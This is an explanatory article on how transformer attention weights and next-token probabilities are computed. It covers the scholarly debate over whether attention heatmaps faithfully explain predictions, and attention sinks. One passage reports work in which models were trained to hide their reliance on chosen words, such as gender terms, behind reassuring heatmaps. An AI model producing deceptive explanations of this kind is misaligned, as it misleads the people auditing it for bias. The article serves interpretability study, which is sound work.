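# What attention weights and confidence scores in neural networks track

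## What are attention weights and confidence scores, and how can they be read?

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. *Attention weights* set how much information from each earlier word goes into processing the current one, and a large weight on a word looks like interest in it. The model also computes *probabilities* for the possible next words. These determine what it writes, and people commonly report them as the model's *confidence*. It is hard to judge whether either number has anything to do with interest or doubt without knowing how the network computes it. The arithmetic is short enough to go through in full.

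### How a transformer computes attention weights

A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The first transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), translated between languages. Its English–German version had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens and gave each one a vector of 512 numbers.

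The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically 12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward part, which processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so a token's vector gathers more context with each layer.

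Jurafsky and Martin show why context matters with a pair of sentences. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", *it* refers to the chicken. If the last word is "wide" instead, *it* refers to the road. The vector for *it* starts out the same in both sentences, so to be useful it has to take in information from *chicken* or *road*. A model that works from left to right has no access to later tokens, so at *it* the context doesn't yet determine which noun is meant. The textbook's diagram of this step gives both nouns high weights, but it is a simplified schematic and doesn't support strong conclusions.

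The mixing itself happens in attention heads, small units that run side by side within a layer. A head has three matrices of learned numbers and multiplies each token's vector by all three, which gives the token a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. For the current token, the head then goes through four steps:

1. It takes the dot product of the token's query with the key of every token so far, including its own. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Each dot product is a score for how well that query and key match.
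2. It divides every score by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a query or key. In the original transformer this was 64, so the divisor was 8.
3. It puts the scores through softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights.
4. It multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds up the results.

With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole procedure fits on a line:

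$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

V is outside the softmax, so the values don't affect the weights. A head can put a weight of 0.67 on a token whose value vector is close to zero, and that token will add almost nothing to the head's output.

A transformer also has many attention weights for each pair of words. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer, each with its own matrices. BERT, an early and much-studied language model, has 144 heads in total, according to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026). Each pair of words in a sentence therefore has 144 attention weights, so a claim that BERT "attended to" a word is based on either one chosen head or an average over several.

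### From scores to next-token probabilities

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the *unembedding* matrix. This gives a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. A sampling program picks one token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

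So one function makes both the attention weights and the probabilities. For scores s₁ to sₙ it is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_k/T}}$$

where T is the *temperature*, a number that divides the scores first. At T = 1 the scores stay as they are. Take the scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the first row below.

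| Scores | Temperature | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

(The middle row adds up to 1.01 only because of rounding.)

Doubling the temperature keeps the options in the same order but can lower the top option's probability from two-thirds to about one-half, even though the network and its input haven't changed. For next-token probabilities, the user can often set the temperature.

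Inside a head, the division by √d_k works like a fixed temperature. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of queries and keys behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so longer vectors produce larger scores. Large scores push softmax to its extremes, where the gradients that drive training almost vanish. For example, raw scores of 16, 8 and 0 would give the top token 0.9997 of the weight, but dividing them by 8 gives 2, 1 and 0 again. How sharply a head seems to "focus" therefore depends partly on a scaling choice made to preserve gradients, although training can always make the scores larger again.

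The last row of the table matters more for what follows. Adding the same constant c to every score multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of softmax by e^c, which cancels. Softmax therefore preserves the gaps between scores but discards their overall level. Similarly, a candidate with 67 per cent of the vote may have won two votes out of three or millions on a large turnout.

In an attention head, three tokens whose keys all match the query badly can get exactly the same weights as three tokens whose keys match it well. The weights must sum to one, so even when a head has nothing useful to fetch, its weight must go somewhere. It often goes to an *attention sink*, a token such as the first one in the text that receives much attention but carries little relevant meaning. Similarly, a high next-token probability means that one token scored well above the others, not that its score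 was high in absolute terms. The probabilities may still be informative, because training could well teach a network to produce nearly equal scores when it has little evidence about the next token and widely spaced scores when it has a lot. Whether a network does this has to be measured, since it doesn't follow from the softmax formula.

### Three numbers that go by the name of confidence

A next-token probability is about a token, and people mostly want to know about an answer. Three quite different numbers fill that gap.

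*Answer probability* is the one closest to the softmax. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the question and the earlier tokens already in place:

$$P(\text{answer})=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_n$$

The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Long answers score low on this measure because they are long, so researchers often take the n-th root, where n is the number of tokens, which here gives 0.71. Both figures are legitimate, but they leave quite different impressions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the probability a model assigns to its answer is the only confidence signal it has by construction, and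 that even in a multiple-choice test someone must decide which tokens count as the answer.

Answer probability applies to a specific string of words. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" make the same claim but split the probability between them, so an answer may have a low probability only because it can be phrased in several ways.

*Agreement across sampled answers* avoids this problem. The researcher asks the model the same question many times, with the temperature above zero so the answers can vary, then groups the answers by meaning and counts how many fall in each group. If seven out of ten answers mean "Paris", the agreement is 0.7. This number also depends on the temperature. Close to zero, the model gives much the same answer every time, so agreement is high even when the answer is poorly supported.

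*Stated confidence* is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "I am 80% sure." The "80" is output text, generated from a softmax over the vocabulary with its own probability (0.3, say), and nothing in the architecture forces that number to match the probability of the answer it describes. A model could give "Canberra" a probability of 0.55, answer Canberra in nine samples out of ten, and write that it is 95% sure. These three figures can differ without contradiction because they measure different things.

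Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn against treating the kinds of confidence as interchangeable. One kind may be well calibrated, meaning that answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, while another kind from the same model is not. They add that users, and the software agents that act on a model's output, see only the generated text. Hardly anyone outside the laboratory therefore sees the number that researchers can study most directly. They also count hedges and refusals as signals of confidence, which makes sense because those are what readers react to.

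### How "attention" got its name

The term "attention" entered machine translation in 2014. Neural translation systems at the time compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck for long sentences. Their system kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted sum of these vectors for each word of the translation, with weights from a softmax. On an English–French test, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a comparable system without the weighted sum scored 17.82.

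Bahdanau and colleagues named their system RNNsearch and wrote mostly about "soft alignment". The word "attention" appears in a short passage that begins with "Intuitively", where they write that the part of the network that produces the translation "decides parts of the source sentence to pay attention to". Within a few sentences, they describe the same number as a weight in a sum, as the probability that a given source word is the origin of a given translated word, and as a reflection of the source word's "importance". Only the first description is in the equation, while the other two are interpretations that could be wrong without making the translations worse.

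"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" plots the attention weights for four sentences, and most of the patterns make linguistic sense. When "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", the large weights run through the English words in reverse, as French word order requires. For the *l'* in "l'homme", the weights cover both "the" and "man", which is useful because the form of a French article depends on the next word. However, four sentences are a small sample, and a sensible-looking pattern is weak evidence about what a network depends on.

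The name caught on anyway. A year later, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) used "attention mechanism" as the ordinary term. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues built an entire architecture on the technique and suggested that, as a side benefit, it "could yield more interpretable models".

The computer scientist Drew McDermott had warned against this sort of naming almost four decades earlier, in the essay *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, or a data structure GOAL, and then takes the label as evidence that the program understands or has goals. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it carries out some part of understanding.

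Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes the warning and gives many modern examples. In one, David Silver, the lead researcher on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, said of a match that only towards the end had AlphaGo "thought it would win". He was describing AlphaGo's confidence, which was a numerical estimate of its chance of winning. Mitchell grants that experts can defend such talk as shorthand, but argues that it misleads the public and can unconsciously influence the experts' own thinking.

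McDermott puts the burden of proof on the programmer. A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND is begging the question "until proven innocent", though the same procedure, renamed G0034, might turn out on inspection to do some understanding. We can apply the same test here by calling an attention weight a *mixing coefficient* and a probability a *normalised score*, and asking what evidence would justify the old names. That depends on how much the old names are taken to mean, which can range from very little to a great deal.

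### Four readings, and the evidence each would need

On the *mathematical* reading, an attention weight is a share in a weighted sum, and a next-token probability is a normalised score. This follows from the equations, so no experiment could overturn it, but it is not very informative. If someone says that a model "attended to" the word *not*, and means only that one head gave *not* a coefficient of 0.4, the statement is true but explains nothing about the model's answer.

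Under the *predictive* reading, the number is used to predict something other than itself. A token with a large attention weight should have *influence*, meaning that removing the token would change the output. An answer with high confidence should tend to be right. Evidence for these predictions comes from many cases. Confidence is straightforward to test by collecting questions with known answers and checking how often the model is right at each confidence level. Testing attention requires *ablation*, which means removing or blanking part of the input or the model and measuring how the output changes.

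Kadem and Zheng describe ablating a head by setting its output to zero or by replacing the output with its average over a dataset. Using the average is less disruptive, because a zero may put the rest of the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation. Redundancy is a harder problem for ablation. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both look dispensable even though removing both may do serious damage.

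A number can pass the predictive test without affecting what the system does, just as a falling barometer forecasts a storm without helping to cause it. Under the *functional* reading, the system must also use the quantity the way a mind uses salience or doubt. In psychology, a thing is salient when it draws the gaze without effort, as a single red shape among black ones does. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, describes the core of attention as "the flexible control of limited computational resources". Doubt makes people check, ask somebody, or hold back.

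To show that a network contains a counterpart to a state such as uncertainty, researchers have to find an internal state that carries the right information and then show that the network's behaviour depends on it. They can look for that state with a *probe*, a small model trained to read some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the network's activations (the numbers its layers compute). A successful probe establishes only that the information is present, and the network may never use it. *Activation steering*, which adds a vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, can show that the network does use it. The evidence would be persuasive if increasing a state of "uncertainty" made a model decline questions, look things up and hedge across many subjects, but much less so if it only made the model say "not sure" more often.

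Testing for causal effect reveals little about attention weights, because the head multiplies each value vector by its weight, so the weight has some effect whenever that vector is not zero. The more useful question is whether the effect amounts to anything like selection under a limit. Next-token probabilities have trouble passing even the causal test because they appear after the last layer. The sampling program uses them, but only the chosen token goes back into the network, so later steps never receive a probability such as 0.67. If a model does act on its uncertainty, it must do so through something earlier in the layers.

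The functional reading doesn't presuppose the predictive one either. A nervous student who distrusts every answer, right or wrong, is full of doubt, but that doubt doesn't predict which answers are wrong. A network could likewise have an internal state that functions as doubt but is badly calibrated.

Last, on the *felt* reading, an experience of interest or doubt accompanies the numbers. No measurement of weights or probabilities is direct evidence for or against this. An argument for it would need a theory of which physical or functional facts accompany experience, and evidence that the network satisfies that theory. A model's own report that it "feels unsure" is weak evidence by itself, because the training text is full of such sentences written by humans, and a model could produce them whether or not it felt anything. Evidence for the functional reading would help a good deal under theories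 that tie experience to what a system does, but hardly at all under theories that tie it to living bodies.

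## Does a high attention weight show that a word influenced the answer?

In the years after Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system, researchers often printed attention weights as heatmaps, with the most heavily weighted words darkest, and read these as the reasons for a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a typical statement from 2016: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". This is the predictive reading, since a word that explains an output should have influenced it. As far as Jain and Wallace knew, nobody had formally tested this reading.

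Their paper started a long dispute, but the experiments conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. In the text classifiers of the time, a high attention weight was a noisy sign of a word's influence, better than a random guess but often worse than other measures that took little compute.

### Jain and Wallace's two tests

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

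They mostly studied the BiLSTM, a recurrent network that predates the transformer. It reads a text one word at a time, once forwards and once backwards, updating a vector at each word. This gives one vector per word, but each vector may contain information about every other word. A single attention layer then combines these vectors and passes the result to a classifier. Because there is only one attention layer, researchers don't have to choose among 144 heads.

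The tasks were seven yes-or-no classifications (such as telling good film reviews from bad ones, or finding diabetes in hospital discharge notes), four kinds of question answering, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each word, Jain and Wallace computed the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as the word's input changes very slightly. They also computed a *leave-one-out* score by deleting the word and measuring how much the output changed.

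The comparison between these measures and attention used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that checks whether two rankings put each pair of words in the same order. It equals 1 if every pair agrees, 0 if half do and −1 if none do, so a τ of 0.4 means that about 70% of pairs agree. For the BiLSTM, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the task and label, and with leave-one-out it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. For a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the averages against gradients were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. The BiLSTM's weak correlation therefore probably arises because it mixes information between words before attention, so the weight at the position of *waste* applies to a vector that also carries information about other words.

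In the second test, the researchers shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and kept everything else in the network fixed. For many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word had held most of the weight. For example, the model gave one film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with a high weight on *waste*. Shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of 0.006.

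They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output nearly unchanged, within 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. To measure how different two sets of weights α and β are, they used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each set with the average of the two:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac12\sum_t \alpha_t\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}+\frac12\sum_t \beta_t\ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t},\qquad m_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\beta_t}{2}$$

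The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical. It reaches its maximum of ln 2, or about 0.69, when the weights fall on entirely different words, whatever the length of the text. For weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, swapping the first and last gives a divergence of 0.25. Jain and Wallace often found alternative weights that came close to the maximum and barely changed the prediction. For the film review, the search moved the weight from *waste* to *was*, and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

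The diabetes notes were an exception. When the model detected diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found only alternative weights that were fairly similar to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few telltale words determine the prediction in these cases.

The arithmetic of the attention layer explains why alternatives are so easy to find. In a yes-or-no classifier of this kind, the prediction is

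$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big)$$

where s_t is the score that the classifier would give to word t's vector alone, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the recurrent layer has spread a review's negative tone so evenly that every vector scores −4.6. The weighted average is then −4.6 whatever the weights are, and the prediction is always 0.01. The word *waste* may still have had a large influence, but it had it earlier, when the recurrent layer copied its meaning into the other vectors. The tolerance of 0.01 also helps the search. Near the extremes, the total can fall from −4.6 to −8 and change the probability by less than 0.01.

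### Setting weights to zero

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently ran an easier test, checking only whether a weight shows the importance of the vector it multiplies, not that of the original word. They set a weight to zero, scaled up the others so that they again summed to one, and reran the classifier. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels.

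One of the networks Serrano and Smith tested applied its final attention layer to sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. They removed the sentence with the highest weight and, separately, a random sentence. In 7.6 to 12.2% of texts, depending on the dataset, only removing the top sentence changed the decision. In 84.2 to 89.6%, neither removal did. Removing the top sentence usually changed the output probabilities more than removing the random one, so its weight did carry information. Serrano and Smith attribute the unchanged decisions partly to repetition, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough for the network to reach the same decision.

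To get around such redundancy, another test removed items one after another, in order of attention weight, until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ordering by attention often beat a random order. But in every network that mixed words before the attention layer, ordering by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ordering by attention did. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

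This result is harder to dismiss than a weak correlation with gradients, because it uses the model's decision as the standard for comparing methods. Gradients were only one of those methods, so they could have done worse than the others, but they did best.

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang later got a more favourable result in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022). They put the highest-weighted vector from each text in one group, the second-highest in another, and so on. They then estimated each group's *mutual information* with the model's output, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the output. In a BiLSTM with Bahdanau and colleagues' scoring function, groups with higher weights tended to have higher mutual information. This pattern became unreliable when weights were nearly equal, and it held less well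 with the scaled dot-product scoring that transformers use.

These findings are compatible with Serrano and Smith's, because a vector can contain a lot of information about the output and still be unnecessary if its neighbours contain the same information.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, were convinced by the experiments showing that attention correlates poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, but they objected to the tests that altered the attention weights. A network learns its attention layer together with everything else, so they saw little sense in replacing the weights by hand and treating the result as the same model's alternative explanation. Jain and Wallace had also searched for altered weights separately for each text. The average film review in their data has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179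 weights to reproduce a single number.

They proposed four tests and ran them on six of the yes-or-no tasks, using the same kind of BiLSTM.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) trained the network with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On two news-sorting tasks, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 of how well it finds the positive cases without false alarms) fell by less than 0.01. They concluded that those tasks can't settle the dispute, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped them. They kept the film-review sentences (SST), which were a borderline case.

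Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the network eight times from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights vary from this alone. On SST the weights stayed similar. For patients without diabetes they varied widely, which makes the different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

One test freezes the BiLSTM's attention weights and uses them in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be of little use there.

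"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) trained a complete second network to match an existing network's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from the original's. The second network used one set of parameters for the whole dataset, so its attention weights couldn't be adjusted separately for each text.

The F1 scores for the four tasks they kept are below. The last row uses weights from the adversary in the simpler network.

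| Network and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
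| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better on all four tasks with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it had learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights clearly aren't arbitrary, and they pick out words that are useful for the task, but it's less clear that they show which words the BiLSTM relied on. A weight could mark a useful word even if the BiLSTM would have given the same answer without it, as Serrano and Smith's removal experiments suggest often happens.

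The adversary's results partly support both sides. Its weights diverged from the original weights by an average of 0.41 to 0.51, out of a possible 0.69, and it was still about as accurate as the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that most of their results here support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they found that the text-by-text search had exaggerated the effect considerably. When they pushed the adversary further, its weights became poor guides for the simple network on every task except anaemia. On diabetes, the adversary itself was less accurate by then, scoring 0.690. On IMDb, it still scored 0.905, but the simple network scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, well below its score with equal weights. A network can evidently classify reviews very well even when its attention weights are a bad guide to which words matter.

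### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Jain and Wallace argued that if a heatmap highlighting *waste* can be replaced by one highlighting *was* without changing the prediction, the two words "cannot simultaneously be responsible", so the original heatmap is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that attention scores provide an explanation, which need not be the only one.

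Attention weights accurately record the proportions in which the BiLSTM combined its vectors, even if other proportions would have produced the same output. Similarly, a bank statement correctly shows which account paid a bill, even if another account could have covered it. But this makes the weights an explanation only in the mathematical sense.

People who look at an attention heatmap usually want to know whether the answer depended on the darkly shaded words. Even then, they can't reasonably expect the heatmap to show the only possible explanation. If a review contains both "waste of time" and "terrible", and either would be enough for a negative verdict, both can reasonably be called reasons for it. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but reply that the model should then highlight all of them.

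The shuffling experiment relies on a much weaker premise, since it doesn't require a single correct explanation. If randomly reassigning the weights leaves the output unchanged, the output didn't depend on how the weights were distributed. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that some of the tasks barely need attention, which explains the result but doesn't make the heatmaps for those tasks any more informative.

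Their objection to altering weights by hand has some merit, since a network may behave oddly with combinations that didn't occur in training. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a stricter version by Grimsley and colleagues, who argue that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can change it in a deep network while keeping all the other variables the same. If this argument ruled out every imperfect intervention, it would also rule out most ablation. The trained adversary avoids the problem of hand-altered weights, but it is a different network, so its weights show what a network could do on the task, not what the original network depended on.

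### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "explanation". A *faithful explanation* correctly identifies what the model's output depended on, while a *plausible explanation* looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A heatmap that highlights the word *waste* in a negative review is plausible, but a reader can't tell from the heatmap alone whether it is faithful.

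Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention's value depends on whether a researcher wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. They thought that neither their own results nor Jain and Wallace's invalidated earlier work offering plausible rationales, though plausibility needs testing on people, which Jain and Wallace hadn't done. They advised caution for anyone who wanted "one true, faithful interpretation" of the link between input and output.

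An attention heatmap can look plausible while badly misrepresenting which words the model relied on. Bastings and Filippova report that Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on a chosen set of words while still demonstrably relying on them. If those words were *he* and *she* in a system for sorting job applications, its heatmaps could look reassuring while gender still affected the results.

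Kadem and Zheng describe two practical checks for faithfulness. Removing the parts that an explanation marks as important should substantially degrade the model's output, and removing the parts it marks as unimportant should have little effect. Redundancy can make these checks misleading too, as Serrano and Smith's repeated sentences show.

Whether a word influenced the answer is a question of faithfulness. Even a sound argument that attention weights are a plausible explanation would not show that the word had an influence.

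### Are gradients a fair standard?

Bastings and Filippova thought that the debate had overlooked an obvious alternative. Its participants mostly wanted to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, apparently to help people who build models. Researchers already had methods designed for that, called saliency methods or *input-attribution methods*. Some use gradients, and others remove words and measure how the prediction changes.

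A model's *sensitivity* to an input is different from the input's contribution to the output. Take the function 3x + y at x = 0 and y = 2. The gradient is 3 for x and 1 for y, so the output is more sensitive to x. But x contributes 0 to the result and y contributes 2, which is what you get by multiplying each gradient by its input. Another method, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero even for an input that matters.

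Attribution methods typically follow the whole computation from the input words to the output. An attention weight describes one step in the middle, when each word's vector may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova add that convenience is a poor reason to prefer attention, since gradients take one line of code and one extra pass through the network. They also argue that researchers who judge attention by how well it matches gradients might as well use the gradients.

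They acknowledge that attribution methods can fail. Deleting a word, like zeroing a head, can put the network in a situation that never occurred in training. Some attribution methods give unreliable results, and no list of scores for single words can fully describe how a deep network reached a prediction. They also accept that attention may help other users with other goals, and that its role inside a model is worth studying.

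Jain and Wallace had likewise said that gradients weren't "ground truth". Their defence was that gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. When several independent measures agree and one differs, it's reasonable to suspect that one, even if none is perfect. They also argued that although unimportant words fall in a more or less random order in any ranking, which lowers τ, this should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores as well.

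The defence therefore depends on the other methods agreeing. *Order in the Court* (2021) called this approach "agreement as evaluation" and noted that other researchers had used it to test new versions of attention. A follow-up applied it to a transformer and found that the other methods no longer agreed.

### What carried over to transformers

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared attention with five attribution methods on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. A transformer has many heads and layers, so for DistilBERT they used *attention rollout*, which combines the weights across layers to estimate how much of each input token could reach the final layer. The table below gives Kendall's τ for IMDb film reviews. The second row leaves out two pairs in which one method is built on the other.

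| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention with each attribution method | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Attribution methods with each other | 0.56 to 0.74 | 0.07 to 0.14 |

In the BiLSTM, attention agreed with the attribution methods less than they agreed with one another, as Jain and Wallace had found. In DistilBERT, attention agreed with some of the attribution methods more than the unrelated methods agreed with one another. Two of the five attribution methods approximate the same quantity, SHAP, yet the τ between them on DistilBERT was only 0.04 to 0.18 across the five datasets.

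Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods, and they doubted that one ideal ranking of words exists. In one example, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average τ was only 0.01 because they ranked the less important words so differently. This weakens Jain and Wallace's first argument as it applies to transformers, but it doesn't show that attention is faithful, since several rankings can disagree and all be wrong. Neely and colleagues recommended trying various methods and having people check the results against human intuition, but that check alone would mostly test plausibility.

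Mathematics offers a way round the lack of an agreed standard, at least for a very small transformer. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analysed a classifier with a single attention layer and derived what two attribution methods would report. One of these, LIME, deletes many random sets of words, records the outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them. Each word's coefficient in the formula is its importance. For a model with one head and a long text without repeated words, the coefficient of word t is roughly

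$$\beta_t\approx\frac32\,W\left(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha'_t v'_t\right)$$

where α_t is the word's attention weight, v_t is its value vector and W is the classifier's final layer. The symbols with primes stand for the same quantities after a blank token has replaced the word.

The attention weight appears in the formula, so it has some connection with influence. Lopardo and colleagues found that it also multiplies the gradient in this model, which helps explain why attention and gradients correlate. But the rest of the formula can cancel the effect of a large weight or reverse it. If W turns a word's value vector into zero, the word's own term is zero whatever its weight. And because weights are never negative, a heatmap of them can't show that a word counted against the prediction. In one review, only the attention weights ranked *popular* first. All the methods treated *questionable* as important,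 but only LIME and gradient-times-input showed that it pushed the prediction towards negative.

These formulas apply to a single layer. Lopardo and colleagues also trained a six-layer transformer and compared LIME with the average attention in its first layer. For one negative review, the correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 when they ignored the signs of the LIME scores. That fits the one-layer analysis, since attention followed the size of the effect but not its direction, but one review is very weak evidence about deeper models.

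### How recent work sees the dispute

Researchers who use attention to interpret their own models tend to adopt Wiegreffe and Pinter's position. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, describes a "prolonged debate" followed by a consensus that attention maps give at least *an* explanation of how a model works. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) makes the same argument for a system that predicts which statutes apply to a legal case. It also reports a test that removes the sentences with the highest attention and checks whether the prediction changes. This test is a better reason to trust the heatmaps than the argument that an explanation need not be unique, because it measures influence directly.

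"Consensus" is too strong a word, though. In *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022), Bibal, Cardon and colleagues had already found a vast literature spread over several fields that communicated too little with each other. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) is more cautious than the physics paper. It warns that attention scores may fail to identify explanations, and reports that methods combining attention with gradients generally do better than attention alone.

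*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and notes that earlier studies mostly dealt with classifiers. Its experiments use models that generate text, including GPT-2 and versions of LLaMA-3.2. They redistribute 16 to 24% of the attention and test whether the models' behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Serrano and Smith had foreseen a difficulty in moving from classifiers to such models. A five-label classifier changes its decision only if something important has changed, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so almost any disturbance may change the next word. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which output changes would count as evidence.

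Kadem and Zheng's review, also from 2026, describes the dispute as a move from looking at attention to intervening on it. They regard attention weights as a partial signal that can help researchers choose which heads or words to test, and ablation as the way to check whether those heads or words influenced the answer.

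## Why do models attend most to tokens that carry little meaning?

In current language models, the largest attention weight usually falls on the first token of the text, which in many models is a start marker identical for every input. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, survey over 200 studies of this pattern, called an attention sink. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the highest weight in 98% of heads. Sinks also form on other tokens, including the marker that separates two passages in BERT and patches of plain background in image models.

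In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues used 170 prompts to measure attention sinks in three Llama 3.1 models. They counted the heads that gave the first token at least 0.8 of their attention weight on average.

| Model | Parameters | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 5,120 | 73% |
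| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 16,128 | 78% |

Most of the sharp focus that heads like these show on a heatmap comes from the sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, computed the entropy of the attention weights in the 8B model, which measures how widely the weights spread. It was 1.21 with the first token included, equivalent to an even spread over about 3 tokens, and 2.61 without it, equivalent to about 14 tokens.

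The heads can't be getting information about the text from the start marker. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first token in a left-to-right model can attend only to itself. Its vector is therefore the same whatever comes after it.

### Somewhere to put the weight

The usual explanation is that softmax makes even a head with nothing useful to fetch put its weight somewhere. A sink lets it do so harmlessly, in four steps:

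1. The head compares the current token's query with every key, and no ordinary token matches well.
2. The first token's score stays roughly the same whatever the query is, so it is now the highest.
3. Softmax gives the first token nearly all the weight.
4. The head multiplies that weight by a value vector close to zero. Its output is then close to zero too, and the layer adds almost nothing to the current token's vector.

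Suppose the first token always scores 0. If three other tokens score 2, 1 and 0, they get 92% of the weight between them. If they score −8, −9 and −10, they get 0.05%. Without the sink, softmax would give the same three weights in both cases. A sink with a steady score therefore keeps some of the information about the overall level of the scores that softmax would otherwise discard.

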